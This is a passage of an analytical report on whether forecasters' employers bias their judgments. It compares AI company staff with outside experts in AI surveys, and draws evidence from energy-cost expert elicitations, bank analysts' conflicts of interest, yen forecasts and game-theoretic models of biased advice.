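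### One company's staff and experts elsewhere

Broad surveys include few people from any one company, and Anthropic's poll of its own staff included no outside experts. The staff's answers can still be roughly compared with results from the other surveys.

The poll's growth figures for 2030, 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, came from the company's economic model, not from respondents' own growth forecasts. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast of average growth to 2030 was 2.4%. AI improved quickly in the several months between the two surveys, but it seems unlikely that the typical American's growth forecast more than doubled in that time. More probably, the model predicts more growth from a given set of beliefs about what AI can do than people would themselves.

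The staff's 17.1% came from the same model, so it probably overstates what they would have said if asked. The company and policy staff whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast growth of 2.5%, or 3.7% assuming rapid progress. Even in the rapid scenario, they typically gave growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 6.5%.

The gap on AI capabilities is harder to explain away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP's eighth wave, in which the panel estimated in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Three months later, more than half of Anthropic's staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030.

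Part of that 20-year gap comes from differences between the questions. Anthropic's staff judged their own jobs, many of which involve software and research, where AI is already strong. The panel judged every desk job, so its date depended on the slowest occupation. Even allowing for that, the staff appear to expect much faster progress than outside experts do, and perhaps than AI company employees in general. LEAP's 339 experts include only 20 people from leading companies, too few to show whether staff at the other leading companies would answer as Anthropic's did.

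### Forecasts tested against events

None of these gaps shows bias until the correct answers are known. In its second wave, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems chosen in 2000, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

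On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

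The outcome for LEAP's question depends on what counts as solving a problem, and the panellists had disagreed about that. Those with high forecasts tended to accept any meaningful contribution from AI, while those with low forecasts read the question more strictly, and one noted that the contribution had to be "likely not producible without AI". Many of the sceptics also relied on a rule of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that at least two years must pass between publication and award. If the question requires an award, the answer for the end of 2027 will be no, because two years from the proof's release runs to November 2028, but the answer for 2030 could still be yes. If a proof is enough, the answer is already yes for all three dates.

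Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. If the answer for 2030 is yes, the median expert's forecast of 20% will score (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The 25th-percentile forecast of 10% will score 0.81, and the 75th-percentile forecast of 50% will score 0.25. An uninformed guess of 50% would also score 0.25, which is better than most of the panel.

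Company staff did not do noticeably better or worse than other experts, because all the groups made similar forecasts. Industry members' access to unpublished work gave them no visible advantage on this question, at least 14 months ahead and in a group where most people did not work at a leading company. Even if they had given 25% and the economists 20%, one event would have been very weak evidence that they knew more, because the outcome would have been only 1.25 times as probable on their forecast as on the economists'. Ten independent questions with the same gap and the same result would raise that ratio to about nine to one.

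Panellists' written reasons show more about commercial stakes than the group figures do. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and the world would see it within a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited him. Murphy and colleagues quote another expert, who gave a low forecast despite "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The Riemann proof does not confirm Hassabis's statement, because it came from a different company and solved a different problem from the one panellists linked to him. But panellists who discounted his claim because of who made it gave forecasts further from the outcome than those who took it as evidence.

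People who knew mathematics made the error too. One mathematician who gave a low forecast wrote that current AI did not seem able to do creative mathematical work at all. The mathematician knew far more than most AI company employees about what a proof would require, but perhaps less about how quickly the models were improving.

Coding forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, from November and December 2025, when the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. For its hard problems, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter on the post noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic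 than it sounds.

In the institute's earlier work, both subject experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests, including one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. When a whole panel underestimates progress, its most optimistic members are the most accurate, so a group that leaned towards the industry's public claims would have scored better on these questions than one that distrusted them. Discounting higher forecasts from company staff as biased would have increased the panel's error.

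That conclusion applies to forecasts of what AI can do, not of its effects on work and the economy. Users' impressions of those effects can be unreliable, as with the software developers who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Most of the surveys' economic forecasts are for 2030 or 2050, so it will be years before anyone can compare their accuracy by employer.

In the Anthropic staff poll, taken three months before the Riemann proof, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859 is surely a discovery of that rank. The staff were therefore closer to the truth than the public, 39% of whom expected such a discovery. It is unclear from this result whether employees had seen early signs of the proof inside the company or were generally optimistic about AI and happened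 to be right.

### Which questions divide respondents by employer

In these surveys, respondents' employers make little or no difference to forecasts of measurable things in the next few years, such as test scores, electricity use or the share of work done with AI. The questionnaire may contribute to this agreement, because people who start from the same number tend to give similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues give panellists historical figures and background for each question. When they asked what share of US work hours AI would assist, they showed every panellist a starting figure of 2%, which a later version of the source raised to about 4%.

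Shared starting points matter less in forecasts of the 2050 economy, because no past figure describes a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. Those forecasts differ mainly between economists and people who study or build AI. Working at a company makes the clearest difference to judgements about whether AI will be good for society, where no agreed measure brings answers closer together. Even on that question, Pew found a gap of only eight points.

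Respondents who work at AI companies have the most direct stake in questions about the companies themselves, but these questions have the least evidence comparing answers by employer. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much top AI companies would be worth per employee. The median expert expected the figure to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. Some respondents probably held shares in those companies. The institute's summary compares experts with superforecasters on several questions from that wave, but does not compare company staff with other experts on this one.

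The published comparisons also don't show how staff at a frontier AI company rate the danger of its own products compared with a competitor's. An employee's answers might be skewed in one direction on valuations and another on safety, and a survey that asks mostly about electricity and test scores would detect neither. LEAP's results are a good reason for officials to stop assuming that company staff inflate forecasts of AI capabilities, but they don't justify letting the same staff judge their employer's safety without checking their answers against other people's.

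## Industry and academic judgments in climate and energy studies

AI surveys mostly compare the average answers of different groups, which doesn't separate the effect of an expert's employer from that of discipline, country or other differences between the groups. Researchers who study energy costs have tried to separate these effects with regression, a statistical method that estimates how much answers change with one characteristic when the others stay the same. They used surveys conducted between 2007 and 2011, in which several teams in the United States and Europe asked experts what nuclear, solar and other technologies would cost in 2030.

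### What experts expected reactors to cost

In *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) pooled three expert surveys. The surveys covered 25 experts questioned by Harvard University, 12 by Carnegie Mellon University, and 30 by the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian research institute founded by the oil and gas company Eni. Each expert estimated a reactor's "overnight" cost, which is the cost of building it per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest during construction. Experts were asked for a median, a low figure that the true cost had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

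Most experts did this for several reactor designs and several levels of government research spending, so 67 people supplied 393 median estimates. These ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt and averaged $4,872. The researchers then fitted an equation of this form:

ln *y* = α + β ln *R* + γ₁(industry) + γ₂(public sector) + γ₃(United States) + γ₄(reactor type) + ε

Here *y* is a median estimate, *R* is the yearly public research budget assumed in the question, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Each term in brackets equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Academics are the baseline, so γ₁ measures the gap between the estimates of an industry expert and an academic from the same region judging the same type of reactor at the same budget.

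The estimated coefficients on the logarithm of cost, relative to academics, were about 0.31 for industry experts (γ₁) and 0.14 for public-sector experts (γ₂). Anadón and colleagues summarise this as industry experts expecting costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts 14% higher. Reading a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage is accurate only for small coefficients. The exact conversion gives 37% for industry (e^0.312 − 1) and 15% for the public sector. If an academic expected a reactor to cost $4,500 per kilowatt, a comparable industry expert would have expected about $6,150, a difference of $1.6 billion for a one-gigawatt plant.

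In surveys about the future cost of nuclear reactors, people from the industry gave the highest estimates, even though companies that want governments and utilities to order reactors have an incentive to make them sound cheap. The gap between their estimates and those of other experts was larger than the effect of public research spending, which the surveys were designed to measure. Doubling that spending lowered the expected cost by less than a tenth.

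Leaving industry out of such a panel would shift its result by much less than 37%. About 27% of the estimates came from industry, 45% from the public sector and 28% from academia. With those shares and the coefficients above, removing the industry estimates lowers the panel's geometric average by about 6%.

The evidence for the gap is weaker than it would be if the 393 estimates were independent. Each expert gave about six on average, and someone who thinks one reactor design will be expensive probably thinks the same of other designs. The 2013 analysis treated the unexplained part of every estimate as independent, which makes chance look like a less likely explanation than it is. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, allowed for this when they analysed a larger collection of energy surveys. In the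 supplement to an early draft, they still found that academics gave significantly lower median costs for nuclear power than industry experts. But when they added a fourth survey, with four experts, the gap roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Two of those four had given costs so high that the researchers cut them off their chart.

Employer also explains little of the experts' disagreement. The research budget alone accounted for 5% of the variation in the nuclear estimates, and adding employer, region and reactor type raised that to 23%. Most of the rest came from differences between individuals.

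### Knowledge of costs or an interest in public money

Anadón and colleagues think industry experts were more likely to consider rising costs of labour, materials, licensing and permits, which academics rarely deal with. Two other results fit this explanation. Public-sector experts, who did not sell reactors, also gave higher estimates than academics. European experts expected costs about a quarter higher than American experts did, and Europe had more recent experience of building nuclear plants and going over budget.

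*Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2018) compared the surveys with past trends and found that nuclear experts were more optimistic than the historical record justified, since costs had mostly risen. The industry's higher cost estimates were therefore closer to past experience. But people who lived through recent overruns can give them too much weight, and if those overruns were unusual, the academics' estimates may turn out to be closer to actual costs.

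The less flattering explanation is that companies wanted public money. Every question specified a level of government research funding, and experts in two of the surveys recommended budgets ranging from 1.5 to 20 times current spending. An industry expert could argue for support by saying that reactors would stay expensive without it. Experts commonly believed in public funding. *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) found that they expected median cost reductions of around 20% from public research for most of the five technologies it covered.

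Academics also have an interest in public research money, probably a more direct one, since grants pay for their laboratories. They gave the lowest cost estimates, which make their field look promising. An interest in funding could therefore explain both high estimates from companies and low ones from universities, so the direction of the gap cannot show whether it did. If industry experts expected costs to fall unusually steeply as the budget rose, that would be better evidence. The main equation cannot test this because it uses the same budget effect, β, for everyone. Anadón and colleagues also tried versions in which the effects of employer and budget could depend on each other. They describe the results as consistent with their others, which is mild evidence against the funding explanation.

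The data cannot settle the matter. Industry includes both reactor manufacturers, which gain from high reactor prices, and the power companies that buy from them, which gain from low ones. People also chose their employers, so the regression cannot separate what a job taught someone from the views that led them to take it. Nobody will know the true 2030 costs for some years.

### Who was more confident

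Overconfidence can mislead an official as much as a biased median. Nemet and colleagues measured the confidence of 169 experts across 16 surveys covering five technologies. They divided the distance between each expert's high and low estimates by the median, so a smaller number means a more confident expert. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts.

Nearly all of that difference came from nuclear power, where academics' ranges were about 21% wider. For the other four technologies, the difference was close to zero. Even the nuclear result is uncertain, because the 2013 analysis had found academics' ranges slightly narrower, though not significantly so.

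Part of the effect may also come from how the researchers measured confidence. An academic who expects a cost between $3,000 and $5,000, with a median of $4,000, scores 0.5. An industry expert who expects between $4,500 and $6,500, with a median of $5,500, scores 0.36. Both ranges are $2,000 wide, but the industry expert looks more confident because the median is higher.

How a survey was run had a clearer effect than where the experts worked. Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, probably because an interviewer can press them to consider unlikely outcomes. An organiser worried about overconfident company staff might achieve more by interviewing everyone in person than by changing the panel.

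### Solar, wind and the costs that followed

Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, repeated the exercise for solar panels with 178 estimates from 39 experts. The type of employer made no significant difference to the median, the best case, the worst case or the width of the range, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Verdolini and colleagues suggest that experts relied on whatever came most easily to mind. In those years, that was delays and rising costs for the nuclear industry and rapidly falling prices for the solar industry.

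On a simple reading of this account, solar company staff should have been more optimistic than academics, but they were not. Nemet and colleagues suggest this was because solar panels had spread so widely that academics had seen much the same trend as industry staff.

| Technology | Experts in the analysis | How industry differed from academics |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 67 | Higher median costs, though one added survey removed the statistical significance |
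| Solar | 39 | No significant difference |
| Biofuels | 24 | Lower best-case costs |
| Bioelectricity | 23 | No significant difference in best-case costs |
| Carbon capture | 8 | Higher best-case costs, on weak evidence |
| Wind | 163 | Modest differences, generally not significant |

Biofuels are the only case that fits the stereotype of an industry overstating its product's prospects. Company staff may have known about cheaper processes that academics hadn't seen, or they may have been promoting their product.

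Verdolini and colleagues' solar paper acknowledges grants from the oil company BP to the Harvard research group that Anadón belonged to, though that doesn't suggest that the results were wrong.

Wind power offers the best check on accuracy, because its costs fell quickly after a large survey. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, Wiser and colleagues (2016) surveyed 163 specialists, whose median forecast was that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030. The experts saw only a 10% chance of a fall of more than 40%. By 2019, costs had already fallen from their 2014 levels by 28% to 36% for onshore wind and by 28% to 49% for offshore wind.

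The type of organisation an expert worked for had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of their forecasts. The most accurate experts had expected lower costs and allowed for more uncertainty. Interest rates and steel prices fell in ways the team had asked experts to ignore, but adjusting for this removed only a little of the error. In 2020, the team surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the earlier group had predicted. They remained unsure how far costs would fall. According to *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, from Berkeley Lab, which ran the surveys, they gave a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 38% to 53% by 2035, depending on the type of wind power, and thought that costs might rise in the near term.

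*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compares forecasts from experts and two simple models with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. One model assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and the other that it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Anadón, one of the researchers, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the technologies were correlated and the study covered one particular period, so the results amount to fewer than six independent tests.

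For 2030, the models' cost estimates were lower than the experts' for the more modular technologies and higher for the less modular ones. Large reactors, which builders assemble on site one at a time, are among the least modular energy technologies. If the same pattern holds for them, the industry's higher estimates will prove more accurate than the academics'.

Battery forecasts have erred in the same direction as those for wind. Expert forecasts for electric trucks put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025). The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall within a decade. Fear of ridicule affects professors and engineers alike, which may be why forecasters' accuracy differs so little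 by employer.

### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

People outside a field tend to suspect that money is involved when its experts disagree. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate, from 0 to 4, how important financial incentives were in creating and sustaining disagreement about climate change. University students and alumni gave an average of 3.2, while climate scientists gave 2.1. Astrophysicists, asked the same question about cosmic rays, a subject with little money at stake, gave 1.2. The climate scientists may have underestimated the influence of money on their field, or the students and alumni may have overestimated it.

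One of the widest gaps in climate surveys was between natural scientists and economists, and had little to do with companies. In *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much economic output the world would lose under several warming scenarios, including 3°C by 2090. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. Economists tended to reason that farming and other weather-dependent industries make up a small part of a rich economy and that people adapt. Natural scientists gave more weight to ecosystem damage and to abrupt climate changes that markets could not adjust to.

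The 37% gap between industry and academic estimates of nuclear costs is small next to the twentyfold difference in Nordhaus's panel. That panel was tiny, and its few natural scientists could not represent their profession, but so large a difference is hard to attribute to chance alone. LEAP's growth forecasts showed a similar but less extreme gap, which also followed discipline more closely than employer.

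### Whether to combine the experts at all

A year after Nordhaus's survey, Granger Morgan and David Keith published *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), based on long structured interviews with 16 leading US climate scientists. One question was how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Morgan and Keith plotted the scientists' probability distributions side by side instead of averaging them. Most overlapped heavily, but one expert's was narrow and far below the rest. Averaging would have made the combined estimate slightly lower and wider, and readers could not have known that one person caused the difference.

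Morgan later turned this practice into a principle. According to a 2018 review by Verdolini and colleagues, he argues that organisers should not combine experts' distributions, because decision-makers need to see how far the experts disagree before deciding what to do about it. This matters most for unlikely events with large consequences. If half of a panel thinks a level of warming would cost 1% of world output and the other half thinks 25%, the average is 13%, which nobody on the panel believes. An official who sees only the average can't tell that the panel is split, or that they need to judge which half understands the climate and the economy better.

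Verdolini and colleagues reply that, on many issues, separate distributions would overwhelm officials with information and leave them to turn it into a decision by themselves, which exposes the decision to their own biases. A simple average also performs well compared with more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. Commercial stakes add a further worry, since an official given 16 distributions can choose the one that suits her, and lobbyists will be willing to help her choose.

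Organisers can publish both the combined figure and the individual answers. Analysts can also test a decision against each expert's probability distribution separately. If a sea wall is worth building under all 16 distributions, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision and no average is needed. If the conclusion changes when analysts use only the industry participants' distributions, officials know that a commercial stake could change the policy.

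### What carries over to forecasts of AI

The regression method should transfer easily to LEAP, which has five times as many experts as the nuclear analysis and whose organisers already record employers and fields. It could estimate how much of any gap between company staff and others remains after adjusting for discipline, seniority and ties to effective altruism. It could still reveal little about frontier AI companies, because they employ too few of the panel's members. Organisers would also need to attach an employer category to each anonymous answer from the start. The datasets Nemet and colleagues received did not include that information, so they had to go back to the original survey teams for it and negotiate over confidentiality.

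Organisers of AI elicitations could also borrow a way of asking questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than forecasting its costs, which experts do badly. Researchers then use the cost record of similar technologies to estimate how quickly its cost will fall. For three technologies with known costs, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual ones by 83% to 100%. The equivalent for AI would be to ask company staff how often their agents' work needs correcting, which they know from experience and others could check, rather than how fast the economy will grow in 2030.

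The energy studies do not support applying a fixed discount to industry forecasts about AI, because the gap between industry and academic estimates varied in size and even direction. Company staff gave higher cost estimates than academics for nuclear power and lower best-case cost estimates for biofuels, while estimates for solar and wind differed little by employer. Both groups tended to underestimate technologies that were improving quickly, as LEAP's panel did with AI in mathematics and coding.

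Energy and AI are least comparable in how their forecasts can be checked. Energy has decades of prices in a single unit, so researchers could show that simple models beat the experts. AI has long records for computing power and some tests, but none for a machine that can do most jobs, the subject of the forecasts that matter most to governments. Nuclear engineers also based their estimates on plants that anyone could visit, while much of what AI company staff know comes from their employers' unreleased models.

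AI companies also have more control over the outcomes their staff forecast. A nuclear engineer who predicts high costs in 2030 has little power to bring them about, whereas people at a frontier AI company help to decide what to build and when to release it. Their forecast of AI in 2030 is therefore partly a statement of the company's plans. That can make it accurate, but an official could still learn little from it about what would happen if the government asked the company to slow down.

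## Why a financial interest can change a forecast

Energy researchers could measure the gap between industry and academic forecasts, but they had to guess at its cause. They did not know what each expert stood to gain, and most of the outcomes were decades away. In finance, by contrast, researchers can see which banks worked for which companies, and they can check forecasts against share prices and exchange rates within months.

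### Japanese companies and the yen

From May 1985 the Japan Center for International Finance telephoned currency experts at the same 44 companies twice a month and asked where the yen would stand against the dollar one, three and six months later. *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (Ito, 1990) compared the answers by type of company. Exporters profit from a weak yen, which makes their goods cheaper abroad, and importers profit from a strong one.

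In the 1988 working-paper version, which covers 51 surveys, Ito reports that the nine exporters forecast a weaker yen than the panel average, by 0.6% at one month, 1.3% at three months and 1.8% at six. The six trading companies, which imported more than they exported, forecast a stronger yen than average by between 0.5% and 1.0%. The five importers also forecast a stronger yen at one month, but at longer horizons their difference from the average could have been chance. Ito called the pattern "wishful expectations".

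These leans were small next to the error everyone shared. The yen rose by about 12% over a typical six months in this period, while the average forecast was for almost no change. The average forecast therefore missed by about 12 points, and the exporters' lean added less than two more. Over one month, the yen rose by 2.1% on average. The panel expected 1.4%, the exporters 0.8% and the trading companies 2.0%. The trading companies were nearly right, perhaps only because the yen happened to move in the direction they wanted.

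Private information probably does not explain the leans, since important news in currency markets is mostly common knowledge. Manipulation, which Ito also considers, would have been difficult. Exporters might have exaggerated to persuade traders to sell yen, since the center gave the panel's average to the press. But one company in a panel of 44 would have had to change its forecast by 4.4% to move the average by 0.1%, and the organisers would probably have noticed. Exporters could not easily collude, because the list of participants was secret. Many Japanese companies set an in-house exchange rate for their accounts, sometimes with a slight bias to encourage the sales department, and this rate may have influenced some respondents. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is wishful thinking.

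Forecasts are not always wishful, even in Japan. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2009) studied 26 years of published growth forecasts from 53 Japanese institutions. The research institutes were the optimists, and the banks' forecasts for the following year were lower than average. Wishful thinking should have made banks, insurers, securities firms and trading companies more optimistic than research institutes, because they all sell more when the economy grows. One reason it didn't may be that a bank gains much less from a slightly higher growth rate than an exporter gains from a weaker yen.

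### Analysts and their banks' clients

Investment banks earn fees by underwriting share offerings, which means selling a company's new shares to investors. The same banks employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how the two roles clashed. Analysts who helped win underwriting work could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those who did not. A Morgan Stanley memo from the early 1990s stated a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

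Michaely and Womack followed 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year, analysts issued 214 "buy" recommendations on them, 112 from the bank that had led the sale and 102 from other banks. Over the next 12 months, the shares that the underwriter's analysts recommended did 5.3% worse than those of similar-sized companies, while the shares that other analysts recommended did 13.1% better. Poor skill alone does not explain the gap, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better when recommending companies that other banks had brought to market.

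*Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) examined 2,400 stock offerings by companies that were already publicly traded. It paired each lead underwriter's analyst with an analyst at an uninvolved bank who had written about the same company at about the same time. The bias depended on which question the analysts were answering.

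| What the analysts judged | Pairs | Underwriter's analyst | Uninvolved analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Yearly earnings growth over five years | 467 | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 |

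The differences in the earnings forecasts could be due to chance, but the difference in the recommendations is far too large for that. Only 0.7% of the underwriters' recommendations were to sell, compared with 5.8% of the others. Anyone can check an earnings forecast when the company publishes its accounts. A growth forecast takes five years to check, and a recommendation often has no date or target price to check it against. Lin and McNichols suggest that analysts may exaggerate where investors are least likely to catch them. They also give an innocent explanation, that companies may hire the banks whose analysts think best of their long-term prospects.

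Investors partly corrected for the bias. Relative to similar-sized companies, the share price fell by about 0.7% over three days when an uninvolved analyst said "hold", and by about 2.8% when the underwriter's analyst did. Investors apparently understood that an underwriter's analyst would rarely say "sell". Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, also found that ratings rose with the size of an analyst's conflict and that investors seemed to discount those ratings.

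Unlike Michaely and Womack, Lin and McNichols found that investors who followed the underwriters' analysts did no worse than those who followed other analysts. The results differ partly because Lin and McNichols compared advice on the same companies and stopped measuring when an analyst changed the recommendation. Mehran and Stulz's review, *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* (2006), concluded that most studies did not find systematic, lasting harm to the analysts' customers. A forecaster's financial interest does less harm when the audience knows about it. Investors knew which bank had underwritten which shares, but an official who reads the average of an AI survey usually doesn't know who gave which answer.

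In 2003 ten large banks reached a $1.4 billion settlement with US regulators. Together with new stock exchange rules, it aimed to separate research from investment banking. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose banks had ties to a company were afterwards no more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ratings became less informative, as did recommendations overall. However, a review by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that most studies linked the reforms to better recommendations. Both accounts suggest that rules can weaken the effect of a financial interest, though Kadan and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't guarantee better advice.

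### A model of misreporting

The analysts' behaviour fits a simple model. An expert believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. She gains *b* for each unit by which she raises her report and loses *k*(*r* − *p*)² for inaccuracy, so her payoff is

*br* − *k*(*r* − *p*)²

Raising the report a little earns her *b* and costs her 2*k*(*r* − *p*). She does best where the two are equal, which gives

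*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*)

An organiser who fines experts in proportion to their Brier scores imposes the squared penalty. The average fine is *k*(*r* − *p*)² plus *kp*(1 − *p*), and the second part doesn't depend on what the expert reports.

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will pass some milestone by 2030. Her penalty rate *k* is $1,000, and she gains $2 for every percentage point she adds, so *b* is $200. Her best report is 0.30 + 200/2,000, or 40%. The extra ten points earn her $20 and cost her $10 in expected fines. If the organiser doubled the penalty rate, she would exaggerate by only five points. If the rate fell to $100, the formula would give 130%, so she would report 100%.

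Under this model, the expert exaggerates by the same amount whatever she believes, except near 0% and 100%. A reader who knew *b* and *k* could therefore subtract ten points and recover her true opinion. Ito's exporters behaved roughly as the model predicts. Their forecasts differed from the average by a fairly constant amount, and they reacted to recent currency movements much as everyone else did. People who sincerely hoped for a weak yen would show the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the exporters lied.

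Most AI surveys set *k* close to zero. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, for example, nobody lost money for a wrong forecast. LEAP pays for accuracy, but nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades. With *k* at zero, any gain would lead a purely selfish expert to answer 0% or 100%. Real experts rarely do, so honesty and reputation must be keeping them from doing so. Anonymity makes reputation matter less, because nobody outside the project can blame a person for a silly answer.

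An informed audience can also discourage exaggeration. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sellside Research*, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues studied analysts' stock recommendations from 1994 to 2000. Analysts whose banks had ties to a company rated it more favourably than other analysts did, but less so when large institutional investors held the stock. Those investors evaluate analysts and decide which brokers earn their commissions.

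In a large survey, *b* is probably tiny as well. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of her company's shares, and each point on a survey's published average raises the company's value by 0.01%, which is worth $200 to her. If she is one of 300 panellists and reports 100% when she believes 30%, the average rises by 0.23 of a point and she gains about $47. Most people would not lie on a professional survey for $47. In a workshop of 15, the same lie would be worth about $930. The 0.01% is invented, but her gain would be 20 times greater in the workshop whatever the figure, because she has 20 times more influence on the average. The sums were far larger for the banks that misreported their borrowing costs to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate set by a small panel.

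A chief executive who makes a public forecast may hold billions of dollars in shares. Investors hear that forecast directly, whereas a survey would average it with 299 others. An official should therefore be more suspicious of a chief executive's interview than of the same person's anonymous answer to a survey.

### What a biased adviser can still convey

The model above assumes that misreporting carries a penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what an adviser can convey when misreporting carries no penalty and the listener knows about the bias.

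Suppose an official must choose a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on AI research. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the official's adviser knows it. The official wants to choose the right number, but the adviser always wants the choice to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the number chosen and the number they wanted.

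If the official believed every number he heard, the adviser would report 0.1 more than the true value. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would start adding 0.2, and the numbers would eventually become uninformative.

A vaguer message avoids this. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right number is below or above 0.3, and the official chooses the middle of the range he hears, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the right number is 0.25, the adviser wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so he truthfully says "below". If it is 0.35, he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he says "above". At exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either message. The adviser never gains by lying, so the official can believe him.

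The adviser can't credibly use a third category. At every boundary he must be indifferent between the two categories that meet there, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1, but three would need at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8, which is more than 1. He can credibly use three categories if the bias is 0.05, and seven if it is 0.01. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the official can learn nothing from him.

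A two-category answer is still useful. Without advice, the official's best choice is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.083. The two-category answer reduces that error by 63%, to 0.031. The official should therefore use a biased adviser's forecast, but only as a rough guide.

Share recommendations are rough categories of this kind, and investors who read an underwriter's "hold" as close to "sell" were working out what the category meant. Similarly, an official who asks an AI company's chief scientist about the risk of a serious accident and hears "4%" may have learned only that the answer is "low".

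People who dislike lying will give more detail than the theory predicts, because it assumes a purely selfish adviser. The theory also overestimates what the official knows by assuming that he knows the exact size and direction of the adviser's bias. The energy surveys showed that even the direction can be hard to guess. Crawford and Sobel also considered only one adviser, and an official may learn more from several whose interests conflict.

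### Forecasters who want attention

Some forecasters gain more from standing out than from forecasting high or low. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) studied economists who contribute to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that publishes dozens of growth forecasts. The newsletter honours the year's most accurate forecaster at a dinner, and the press rarely mentions the least accurate. An economist who makes the same forecast as everyone else shares the credit if it is right.

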